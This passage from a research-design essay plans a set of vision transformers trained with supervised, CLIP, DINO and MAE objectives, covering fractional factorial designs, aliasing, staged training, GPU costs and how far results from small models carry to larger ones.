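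Corrections for multiple tests don't protect against choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Leutenegger made 40 comparisons and treated seven as primary, but chose those seven during a revision. All seven remained significant after two standard corrections. Even so, according to a revision note, the main result, an advantage for untrained networks in the early visual area V1, isn't robust. In a re-analysis, standardising the models' units changed the difference from +0.030 to −0.011.

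Circuit studies involve at least as many choices, including the readout, ablation type, dictionary size and faithfulness threshold. The zoo's makers should fix these choices and name two or three primary outcomes before training starts. One could be the difference between within-objective and between-objective overlap for CLIP and DINO, averaged over a fixed list of classes. Another could be how much each of these models relies on text features when it recognises written words. Other results would be exploratory, and researchers could test the most interesting ones on new seeds.

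With three primary outcomes and a Bonferroni correction, six seeds per objective would detect an effect of two standard deviations with about 71% power, and seven would give about 81%. Seven seeds therefore seem a reasonable target for the cell where the zoo makes its main comparison between objectives. Three would be enough only for very large effects, or for effects that are similar in several cells.

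## Which combinations need to be trained?

The reference grid is a worked example that crosses five factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Objective | supervised, CLIP, DINO, MAE |
| Data source | ImageNet-21k, web images |
| Patch size | 32 pixels, 16 pixels |
| Model size | ViT-S, ViT-B |
| Recipe | stochastic depth off, stochastic depth on |

A setting is one combination of data source, patch size, model size and recipe. The grid has 16 settings with four objectives in each, which gives 64 cells, or 320 training runs with five seeds per cell. The zoo's makers can answer most of their questions with far fewer runs if they choose the cells carefully.

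### Changing one factor at a time

One way to save runs is to start from one cell and change a single factor at a time. If the starting cell is CLIP trained on web images, this takes eight cells: the starting cell, three with other objectives, and four that each change one of the other factors.

In the fur example, this plan would miss that the effects of objective and dataset don't simply add. Removing fur features lowered the cat score by 30% for CLIP trained on web images. Switching to DINO increased that drop by 20 percentage points, and switching to ImageNet increased it by 25, so adding the effects predicts a 75% drop for DINO on ImageNet. The actual drop was 45%, but the plan doesn't include training that model.

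In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) found a similar problem in a language model with about 51 million parameters. Adding an attention gate to the unmodified model lowered its loss by 0.019. Averaged over the 16 combinations of four other changes, the gate raised the loss by 0.002, which was within the margin of error. The 0.019 drop came from one pair of runs, but it is almost four times the standard error for such a pair, as estimated from the study's variation between seeds.

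Changing one factor at a time also wastes runs. Stat-Ease, which makes software for designing experiments, compares this approach with a factorial design for three factors with two levels each. The factorial design needs eight runs, one per combination, and estimates each effect by comparing four runs with the other four. Changing one factor at a time needs 16 runs for similar precision, with four for the starting combination and four for each of the three changes.

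Likewise, with one seed per cell, the reference grid's 64 runs compare 16 CLIP models with 16 DINO models and 32 small-patch models with 32 large-patch ones. With 64 runs, the one-at-a-time plan would compare only eight models with eight others each time. A balanced factorial therefore doesn't need every seed in every cell. For example, the zoo of 728 fine-tuned ViTs by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues has only one or two seeds for each combination of settings.

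The saving depends on the effect being similar across settings. *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* makes the same point about medical trials. When the effect changes direction between datasets, as in the fur example, a precise average isn't much use.

Some cells still need repeated runs. Sengupta first estimated the standard deviation between runs from the spread of the effects, assuming that most were close to zero, and got about 0.020. Repeated runs gave 0.0036, so the first estimate had hidden several real effects. Measuring overlap between circuits also requires repeats, because the seed baseline compares two models from the same cell.

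### Training half of the grid

A fractional design trains a balanced selection of the cells. To select them, the makers first code each level as −1 or +1. In the table of factors above, the first level of data source (C), patch size (D), model size (E) and recipe (F) is coded −1 and the second +1. The training objective has four levels, so it needs two columns, A and B. NIST's *Three-level, mixed-level and fractional factorial designs* and SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure* both describe this method.

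| Objective | A | B | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| CLIP | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| DINO | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| MAE | +1 | +1 | +1 |

All three columns are part of the effect of the objective. Column B compares the two objectives that use only images with the two that use labels or captions. Column AB compares supervised and MAE models with CLIP and DINO models.

The makers then keep the cells where A × B × C × D × E × F = +1. For a CLIP ViT-B trained on web images with 16-pixel patches and no stochastic depth, the product is (+1)(−1)(+1)(+1)(+1)(−1) = +1, so they train this model. With stochastic depth on, the product is −1, so they leave that model out. This rule keeps 32 cells, with eight for each objective and 16 for each level of every other factor.

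Training only the selected cells aliases some effects with each other, because the product is always +1 in those cells and some columns become identical. Statisticians write this rule as I = ABCDEF, where I is a column of +1s. To find what an effect is aliased with, they multiply it by ABCDEF and cancel any letter that appears twice, as Minitab's *What is a defining relation in a two-level factorial design?* explains. For example, CD × ABCDEF = ABEF, so the interaction between data and patch size can't be separated from an interaction between objective, model size and recipe.

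| Effect | Columns | Aliased with | Factors in the alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | A, B, AB | BCDEF, ACDEF, CDEF | 5, 5, 4 |
| Data | C | ABDEF | 4 |
| Objective × data | AC, BC, ABC | BDEF, ADEF, DEF | 4, 4, 3 |
| Data × patch size | CD | ABEF | 3 |

The other factors follow the same pattern. Main effects and two-factor interactions take up 25 of the 32 columns, and none of them is aliased with another. The design can therefore estimate them all if interactions between three or more factors are negligible. Six of the remaining columns each mix two three-factor interactions, and the last holds the overall average.

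*Design of Experiments for Screening (2015)* calls the assumption that simple effects matter most "effect hierarchy". *Comparing Simulated Emission from Molecular Clouds Using Experimental Design (2014)* compared a half fraction with the full factorial in an astronomy simulation. The significant effects had the same signs and relative sizes in both, but were less significant in the half fraction. This is mild support for the assumption, since the half fraction is a subset of the full design.

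The assumption may fail for ViTs in at least one case. Steiner and colleagues found that the effect of regularisation and augmentation depended on both the dataset and the model size, which suggests a data × size × recipe interaction (CEF). In the half fraction, CEF is aliased with ABD, which is part of the interaction between objective and patch size. The zoo's two datasets have the same number of images, which should weaken CEF but might not remove it.

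Aliased effects can also be hard to interpret when they are small but real. In Sengupta's study, which trained 16 of 32 combinations twice each, the Muon optimiser seemed to reduce the loss by 0.063 without a change to the attention layers and by 0.038 with it. The difference may not come entirely from the interaction between Muon and the attention change, because the design aliases that interaction with one between the other three changes. Repeating the runs made the estimate more precise but did not separate the two interactions.

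The half fraction limits circuit comparisons in a way the alias table doesn't show. CLIP and DINO share eight settings, and supervised classification and MAE share the other eight, so CLIP and supervised models never share a setting. Researchers can still compare their average reliance on fur, because the other factors balance out, but they can't measure how much a CLIP circuit overlaps with a supervised one without also changing a factor besides the objective. With the coding above, they can at least compare CLIP and DINO circuits at the same setting.

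If the aliases turn out to matter, the makers can train the other 32 cells later. ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* shows, for a smaller design, how combining opposite fractions separates aliased effects. Here, reversing the signs in a single column gives the missing half. The reference's usual method, reversing the sign of every factor, would reproduce the same 32 cells because the six sign changes cancel out. A software update that shifted all the later results by the same amount would affect only the estimate of the five-factor interaction.

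### Why a quarter is too few

A quarter design has 16 cells and needs two rules, such as ABCE = +1 and BCDF = +1. Under the first rule, AB equals CE, so part of the objective's effect (AB) is now aliased with the interaction between data and model size (CE).

Suppose the objective has no effect on how much a model relies on fur, but larger models rely on it less when they train on web images. The table shows made-up values for how much the cat score drops when fur features are removed, and lists the objectives that the quarter design trains in each combination.

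| | ViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 40% (supervised, MAE) | 40% (CLIP, DINO) |
| Web images | 40% (CLIP, DINO) | 20% (supervised, MAE) |

The supervised and MAE models lose 30% on average and the CLIP and DINO models lose 40%, which looks like a 10-point effect of the objective. An interaction between factors is plausible, since Fan and colleagues found that DINOv2 improved with model size when trained on web images but not when trained on ImageNet.

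Choosing different rules doesn't help. Two rules always imply a third (here, ADEF = +1), and each letter appears in either none or two of the three. The letters C to F can therefore appear at most eight times in total, so at least one of the three rules contains two or fewer of them. That rule aliases either part of the objective's effect with a two-factor interaction (or something simpler), or two other factors with each other. This quarter also includes only one objective in each of the 16 settings, so no two objectives could be compared under matched conditions.

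Wright-Hughes, Willis and colleagues (2022) faced a similar choice in *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features*, which tested six changes to reports on the quality of medical care. They used half of the 64 possible combinations because using only a quarter would have made two-factor interactions hard to interpret. None of the six changes had a clear effect by itself on whether staff intended to follow the standard, but some combinations seemed to. The best and worst of many combinations will differ partly by chance, so this result supports keeping interactions in the design more than it supports those particular interactions.

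Designers often summarise aliasing by the design's resolution, which is the length of the shortest word in the defining relation (Beder and Diestelkamp, 2015, *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs*). Writing out the aliases is safer. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) describes a design with D = AB and E = AC as resolution IV, but the words ABD and ACE have three letters, so the resolution is III and main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions. The mistake probably didn't affect the results, because the experiments used a balanced set of images instead of the eight-run design. For the zoo, the word ABCDEF has six letters but covers only five factors, so even a correct letter count would overstate the half fraction's resolution.

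A quarter of the combinations could still be useful for testing the training code. *Application of the multiphase optimization strategy to a pilot study* ran 16 of 256 combinations of a health programme and accepted the aliasing because it was only testing whether the programme was feasible. Sixteen short runs would try every objective in four settings and might expose a broken data loader before the full-length runs start.

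### Cells that are impossible or unfair

With machine-made labels and captions for both data sources, every combination in the reference grid can be trained. If the labels on web images turn out to be too poor to use, the makers should leave out the supervised models on web images and compare all four objectives on ImageNet and the other three on both sources. Using SuperClass in place of the missing models would put two different objectives under one name.

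An objective that trains but performs badly is harder to deal with. For example, MAE might learn little in a ViT-S with 32-pixel patches. If training was stable and followed the agreed rules, the poor performance is a result, and the model should stay in the zoo with its accuracy reported next to its circuits. Falk and colleagues likewise kept weak fine-tuned models so that others could study the effect of each setting. Excluding weak models after training could remove mostly MAE models and make the remaining MAE models look unusually good.

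Unstable runs need a rule that applies equally to every cell. *CanViT (2026)* used a checkpoint from 92% of the way through pretraining on ImageNet-1k because the run became unstable late in training. The ImageNet-21k run stayed stable, so the comparison between the two datasets also includes a small difference in training length. A zoo with saved checkpoints could finish both models from the same earlier point.

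The rule should be based on loss curves rather than on how far a model's accuracy is from the average for its cell. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the mean of ten seeds. With five seeds or fewer, no run can be that far from the mean, however badly it fails, because the failed run also increases the standard deviation. If a run diverges, the makers could try one new seed and publish both attempts.

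Missing cells make simple averages misleading. For example, CLIP and DINO might both lose 30% of their cat score on web images and 50% on ImageNet, with four cells for each combination of objective and data source. CLIP's average loss is then 40%. If three of DINO's ImageNet cells fail, its average loss over the remaining five is 34%, even though the objective makes no difference. Comparing the objectives within each data source and then averaging the two differences gives the correct answer of zero.

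Regression does much the same, but its estimates depend on which interactions researchers include. Stat-Ease's *Randomized Factorial Designs* gives a similar warning about irregular fractions. The makers should therefore choose the regression terms before training and report the result with and without the doubtful interactions.

### Other ways to use the runs

For a single question about CLIP and DINO, a matched pair with many seeds is better than a grid. Thirty-two runs would give 16 seeds for each objective in one setting, enough to detect an effect of about one standard deviation with 80% power. The half fraction with one seed per cell has eight runs for each objective, so an effect would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations to be detected with the same power. The matched pair would also give a good seed baseline, but it couldn't show whether the result holds for other data or model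 sizes.

Researchers can sometimes find matched pairs among public models. *SEMASIA (2026)* compares checkpoints that differ in one condition, such as a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k with and without augmentation and regularisation. But none of its five conditions varies the training objective.

Random sampling with regression makes more sense when there are many factors or continuous ones, such as learning rate and crop size. *Designing Complex Experiments by Applying Unsupervised Machine Learning (2021)* tuned nine properties of a small image classifier, which gave 7,200 combinations, more than anyone would want to train as ViTs. With only 64 cells, random sampling mainly adds imbalance. A random selection of 32 cells would contain 8 per objective on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so one objective could easily get 6 cells and another 10.

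An algorithm can choose a more balanced subset when no regular fraction fits. *Emotional expression in music* used one to choose from a grid of 14,400 combinations, keeping the levels roughly equal for main effects and two-factor interactions. This would be useful if the zoo's makers added a fifth objective or a third dataset.

All these designs require a guess about seed variation. A staged design is the best choice when that guess could be badly wrong, as it could be for ViT circuits.

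### A proposed staged plan

This plan is a proposal, and nobody has tested it. The main setting is web images, 16-pixel patches, ViT-B and no stochastic depth.

| Stage | Models to train | New runs | Result that would justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | all four objectives in the main setting, three seeds each, plus one shape-only and one texture-only control model | 14 | the circuit measurements distinguish the two controls, and circuits from different seeds overlap clearly more than chance |
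| Core | four more seeds per objective in the main setting, and three per objective in the other three combinations of data and model size | 52 | at least one primary outcome differs between objectives by more than seeds and test images can explain |
| First extension | all four objectives in the main setting with 32-pixel patches, then with 16-pixel patches and stochastic depth, three seeds each | 24 | the difference between objectives clearly changes with patch size or stochastic depth |
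| Second extension | the remaining 40 cells, one seed each | 40 | |

The decision to continue after the pilot shouldn't depend on how different CLIP and DINO look. The pilot models will also be part of the core analysis, so continuing only after a promising difference would exaggerate the final effect. The pilot's estimate of seed variation will be rough. With three seeds for each of four objectives, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate, even if it is the same for every objective. If the estimate is much larger than expected, the makers should add seeds in the main setting before adding new settings.

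After the core stage, the zoo would have 64 models, not counting controls, with seven seeds per objective in the main setting. That would be enough to detect an average difference between CLIP and DINO of about 1.1 standard deviations with 80% power. A change in that difference from ImageNet to web images would have to be about 2.1 standard deviations to be detectable.

The half fraction with two seeds per cell would also take 64 runs. It would cover patch size and recipe from the start, so it is better for a zoo used mainly to measure one number per model. The core stage seems better for comparing circuits because all four objectives share every setting, which allows matched comparisons between any two.

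The first extension changes one factor at a time but does so for every objective, so it can still show whether a factor's effect in the main setting depends on the objective. With three seeds per new cell, it would reliably detect only large changes, of about 2.7 standard deviations. The makers could skip the stochastic depth models if the test on existing AugReg checkpoints finds almost no effect on circuits. If only patch size matters, they could train just the 12 missing cells with 32-pixel patches and no stochastic depth.

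Completing the grid would bring the total to 128 models plus the two controls, while training five seeds in every cell would require 320 models. The smaller checks on additional objectives, original labels and captions, and shared training settings would add 27 more. If CLIP and the supervised models clearly differ in the core stage, training SuperClass to help explain the difference would probably be more useful than completing the grid.

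## What would the zoo cost, and would small models be informative?

Training the full reference grid with five seeds per cell would take roughly 60,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU. That would cost $120,000 to $220,000 at late-2026 rental prices. The plan's core stage would take a little over a third of that GPU time. These figures are based on a count of the multiplications inside a ViT.

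### The cost of one image

For N tokens of width d, one layer of a ViT needs about

12Nd² + 2N²d multiply-adds

The first term comes from the weight matrices. Attention multiplies each token by four d × d matrices, which contributes 4Nd², and the MLP expands each token to 4d values and then reduces it back to d, which contributes 8Nd². The second term comes from comparing every token with every other (N²d) and adding up their contents (another N²d).

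A ViT-B with 16-pixel patches has 197 tokens of width 768, so each layer needs 1.394 + 0.060 = 1.454 billion multiply-adds and 12 layers need 17.4 billion. Turning the patches into tokens adds another 0.1 billion. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lists 17.6 billion for this backbone, which is close to the formula's total.

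| Billions of multiply-adds per image | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-pixel patches | 1.1 | 4.4 | 15.4 |
| 16-pixel patches | 4.6 | 17.6 | 61.6 |

Moving from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches multiplies compute by about four, and so does moving from ViT-S to ViT-B. The attention term is only 4% of the total for ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, so compute is almost proportional to the number of tokens.

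Training also requires computing gradients for the activations and weights, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the total is about three times the numbers in the table. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so a supervised ViT-B with 16-pixel patches needs about 105 billion operations per image, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ for 400 million images.

### Equal images, unequal compute

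The other objectives require different amounts of computation per image. This table gives my estimates for a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, in billions of multiply-adds. I assume ten crops for DINO and an eight-layer decoder of width 512 for MAE.

| Objective | Forward pass, trained networks | Forward pass, teacher | Training total | Relative to supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 17.6 | – | 53 | 1.0 |
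| CLIP | 17.6 + 3.0 for the text encoder | – | 62 | 1.2 |
| DINO | 60.6 | 35.1 | 217 | 4.1 |
| MAE | 4.4 + 5.4 for the decoder | – | 29 | 0.6 |

DINO's teacher has no backward pass, so only its forward pass counts toward training compute. MAE's decoder uses more compute than its backbone because the decoder processes all the patches and the backbone processes only a quarter of them.

These ratios change with the size of the backbone. CLIP's text encoder uses the same amount of compute with every backbone, so it adds 17% to the compute for a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches but more than triples the compute for a ViT-S with 32-pixel patches. MAE uses less compute than supervised training for ViT-B but more for ViT-S, whose tokens are narrower than the decoder's. If every model trains on the same number of images, DINO therefore uses about seven times as much compute as MAE in one setting and about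 three times as much in another.

### From operations to GPU hours

Liu and colleagues trained their matched CLIP and DINO on four A100s for three days, or 288 GPU hours. It is unclear from the paper whether this was for each model or for both. At 288 hours per run, the full grid of 320 runs would take about 92,000 A100 hours, and the half design about 46,000. If the 288 hours covered both models, both estimates would halve.

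A flat rate is wrong for most of the zoo anyway. Those two models were ViT-Bs with 16-pixel patches, the most expensive setting in the grid, but each processed only 200 million images, half as many as each of the zoo's models would.

Liu and colleagues also report that the original CLIP model took 73,000 hours to train on V100s, an older GPU, while the original DINO model took 1,000. CLIP processed 33 times as many images, which explains most of the difference. But CLIP still took about twice as long per image, even though DINO should need more compute per image at equal size. The figures probably come from backbones of different sizes, so they are a poor guide to how switching objectives would change training time.

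A better guide is the table of GPU hours in Cherti and colleagues' paper. They trained nine CLIP models with this backbone, which took between 228 and 491 GPU hours per 400 million image-caption pairs, with a median of 306. If those GPUs were comparable to A100s, each billion training multiply-adds per image costs about five A100 hours over a 400-million-image run. Applying this rate to the other cells gives the following estimates:

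| A100 hours per run of 400 million images | Supervised | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 32-pixel patches | 15 | 60 | 70 | 25 |
| ViT-S, 16-pixel patches | 70 | 115 | 280 | 95 |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | 65 | 110 | 280 | 40 |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | 260 | 305 | 1,080 | 145 |

The reference grid has four cells for each of these combinations (two data sources by two recipes), with five seeds per cell, so each combination needs 20 runs. The whole grid takes about 60,000 hours. DINO with the largest backbone and the small patches uses 36% of those hours but makes up only 20 of the 320 runs. Dropping DINO's small crops would save about 12,000 hours but make DINO less like the version people use.

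The estimates for the cells that need less compute are probably too low, because small networks use a GPU less efficiently. Cherti and colleagues' CLIP models with 32-pixel patches took a median of 150 hours per 400 million pairs, not 110. If every cell outside the bottom row exceeded its estimate by the same proportion, the grid would take nearly 70,000 hours.

Spreading a run over many GPUs can also increase the GPU hours it needs. One of their ViT-B models with 32-pixel patches took 11,177 GPU hours on 128 GPUs, and another took 42,307 on 824 GPUs for the same number of images, although the datasets and batch sizes differed. In *How to Scale Your EMA* (2023), training a ViT with BYOL took 48 hours on 16 GPUs and 15 hours on 128, so the faster run used 2.5 times as many GPU hours. A zoo's makers can largely avoid this by training many models at once on a few GPUs each.

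### What the different plans would cost

Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, compared hourly prices for a 40 GB A100 in November 2026. The price was $1.99 at Lambda, $2.74 at AWS and $3.67 at Google Cloud. The median price on one marketplace was $0.59, but it was based on only two hosts.

| Plan | Models | A100 hours | At $1.99 per hour | At $3.67 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 14 | 5,900 | $12,000 | $22,000 |
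| Pilot and core stage | 66 | 22,000 | $43,000 | $80,000 |
| Half design, five seeds per cell | 160 | 30,000 | $60,000 | $111,000 |
| Full grid, five seeds per cell | 320 | 60,000 | $120,000 | $221,000 |

The core stage takes more compute per model than the full grid because most of its models are ViT-Bs and all use 16-pixel patches.

GPU rental prices could easily change before the zoo is finished. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in autumn 2026 than at the start of the year. GPUs may also be unavailable, since on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

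The newer H100 might be cheaper overall. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 an hour for actual transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At the transaction price, an H100 saves money over Lambda's A100 if it trains these models at least 1.4 times as fast. At the advertised median, it would have to be at least 1.8 times as fast. A short test run on each GPU would show which is cheaper.

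### Costs that are easy to forget

Tuning can take more compute than the final runs. *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026) describes a sweep of 48 ViT runs to choose learning rates, at about 2.8 hours each, and 12 final ViT runs, at about 6.4 hours each. The sweep therefore took about 134 hours and the final runs about 77. The paper's overall total also excludes unlogged pilot runs. The zoo's 72 short tuning runs would take about 2,100 hours, a smaller share of its budget than the sweep was in that paper.

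Some runs will fail. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among 50 language models, so allowing 10% for repeats seems cautious enough. The machine-made captions also take GPU time. Generating 100 million captions, five for each of 20 million images, would take about 1,400 hours at an assumed 20 captions per second.

Each model also needs its own SAEs. Those that Joseph and colleagues released for CLIP and DINO have 49,152 features per layer. A set for all 12 layers has about 900 million weights, more than ten times as many as the backbone, but training it takes only one pass through ImageNet, or about nine A100 hours at the rate used above. Finding good settings takes more compute, because Joseph and colleagues searched over wide ranges of learning rates and sparsity penalties. The zoo's makers could do this search for one model per objective and size and reuse the settings.

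| Extra cost for the core stage | A100 hours |
|---|---|
| Tuning | 2,100 |
| Repeating failed runs (10%) | 2,200 |
| Captions | 1,400 |
| Two sets of SAEs per model, plus a search with nine settings | 1,200 |

Together, these add almost a third to the core stage and bring it to about 29,000 hours.

CLTs are harder to fit in GPU memory. With the same number of features per layer, a 12-layer CLT has 12 encoder matrices and 78 decoder matrices, or 3.4 billion weights. Training with an ordinary optimiser stores four numbers for each weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), which takes 54 GB in 32-bit precision. That is too much for a 40 GB A100, so the zoo's makers would need a smaller dictionary or a larger GPU. Thunder Compute gives a price range of $1.09 to $5.07 per hour for the 80 GB A100.

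Storage costs little by comparison. Saving 20 checkpoints from each of the 320 runs would take about 1.4 TB for the backbones alone, at four bytes per parameter. Half of the models have 86 million parameters and take 6.9 GB per run. The other half are ViT-Ss, which have 22 million parameters and take 1.8 GB per run.

Other files add to the storage needed. The design requires finishing training from a checkpoint to compare models at equal compute, so the makers also need to save the optimiser's two running averages, which triples the checkpoint's size. They should also keep CLIP's text encoder, DINO's teacher and MAE's decoder, which are needed to use the native loss as a readout. Two sets of SAEs for one ViT-B take about 7 GB, as much as the weights of its 20 checkpoints.

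More frequent checkpoints may be worth the storage. Van der Wal and colleagues saved 154 per run, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Saving that many for each of 320 ViT-Bs would take 17 TB. Dense early checkpoints would help researchers see when circuits form, and nobody can add them after the run. The zoo's makers should also arrange permanent hosting before they start.

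### The case against small models

A sceptic could say that the money would buy an accurate account of models nobody uses. The networks people want to understand, such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, were trained on far more than 10 million images. If some of their circuits appear only with that much data, the zoo's models won't have them.

The number of different images matters for accuracy. Cherti and colleagues trained CLIP on LAION subsets of different sizes while keeping the total number of images seen, counting repeats, at three billion. In the 80-million-image subset, each image appeared about 38 times, close to the 40 repeats in the zoo's design.

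| Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy (%) after 3 billion images | 80 million different images | 2 billion different images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | 51.9 | 57.4 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | 57.6 | 61.8 | 4.2 |
| ViT-L, 14-pixel patches | 61.1 | 68.9 | 7.8 |

The smaller dataset hurt the largest model most. Training for longer didn't make up for it, since the ViT-L reached 64.8% after 34 billion images from the small set, compared with 75.2% from the large one. The zoo would train on an eighth as many different images as the smaller set contains.

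Longer training also improves some abilities more than others. When Fan and colleagues trained their largest DINOv2 model on one to eight billion images, its scores on questions about spatial and visual details stopped improving after two billion. Its scores on text and charts were still improving at eight billion, where they nearly matched CLIP's. The zoo's DINO models would train on only 400 million images. If they had weak circuits for reading, this might be because DINO is slow to learn reading, and a large DINO model might have strong ones.

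Adding a ViT-L to the grid wouldn't solve this. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), whose experiments took 2.2 million A100 hours, finds that large CLIP-type models do worse than smaller ones when both are trained with the same small amount of compute. The larger models need training on more images before their advantage appears. A ViT-L trained on 400 million images would therefore be a poor stand-in for a typical large model, and it would cost more to train than the ViT-B.

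### What small models can still show

Small models can be informative because the zoo only needs to show whether changing the objective changes a circuit when everything else stays the same. It doesn't need to reproduce DINOv3. Public models can't provide this comparison at any size. If captions strengthen a reading circuit in small models trained on identical images, then captions can at least have that effect, and a researcher who finds a strong reading circuit in SigLIP 2 has a tested explanation to start from.

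Studies of language models give some support for extrapolating from small models to larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues probed models from 14 million to 410 million parameters for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech. The representations changed along similar paths at every size, and they concluded that trends in small models reliably predict those in larger ones. Tigges and colleagues found much the same circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

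I find this only moderately reassuring. Accuracy on some tasks fell late in training in every PolyPythias model except the largest, so small models have their own problems. More importantly, all of these models had the same training objective. The results suggest that a circuit can persist as models get larger, but for the zoo to be informative, differences between objectives must persist too, and the difference between CLIP and DINOv2 in question answering changed sign between one and seven billion parameters.

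The zoo's two model sizes provide a first check on whether its findings extend to larger models. If the difference between CLIP and DINO circuits changes a lot from ViT-S to ViT-B, researchers should not extrapolate it to larger models. If it stays the same, that is mild evidence that it would persist. But ViT-B has only four times as many parameters as ViT-S, while a seven-billion-parameter model is about 80 times as large as ViT-B.

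### Anchor runs and public checkpoints

A few larger models could serve as anchors to test whether the zoo's main result holds closer to the scale people care about. These could be a CLIP and a DINO ViT-L with 16-pixel patches, each trained on a billion samples from 100 million distinct images. By the same method as before, CLIP would take about 2,400 A100 hours and DINO about 9,500. Together they would take more than half as much compute as the core stage, not counting captioning for the extra images.

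These anchors would differ from the zoo's models in size, number of different images and length of training. If the zoo's result reappeared, it would hold across all three changes, but if it disappeared, the makers wouldn't know which change was responsible. Training two ViT-Bs on the same billion images would take about 3,500 hours and help separate the effect of size from that of data. It would be sensible to train this pair first because it needs less compute.

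One anchor per objective isn't enough to measure variation between seeds. The zoo's own seed baseline would have to serve instead, and it may underestimate that variation in the anchors, because both outliers in PolyPythias were among the largest models.

Public checkpoints can test part of the problem without any new training. Cherti and colleagues trained 27 CLIP models, covering every combination of three backbones, three dataset sizes and three training lengths, and said they would release them. Researchers could trace a cat circuit and a reading circuit in each model and measure how much they differ between models trained on 80 million images and those trained on two billion. The models all share one objective, each combination was run only once, and the batch size and learning rate vary somewhat. Even so, I would do this before paying for anchors. If the circuits hardly changed with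 the amount of data, the objection to training on 10 million images would be much weaker. If they changed a lot, the makers should consider spending the budget on fewer models and more images.

Tests on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 would be weaker evidence. The zoo's makers could publish a prediction based on the zoo, for example that the reading circuit is stronger in SigLIP 2, and then check it. But SigLIP 2's training images could also make the circuit stronger, so a correct prediction wouldn't confirm that the training objective is the cause. If the prediction is wrong, the effect may not hold at larger scale, or differences in data and training recipe may outweigh it.

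If a circuit doesn't form in any of the small models, comparing them won't show which objective produces it. A researcher who wants to know how DINOv3 distinguishes two orchid species would do better to spend the money on studying DINOv3 directly.
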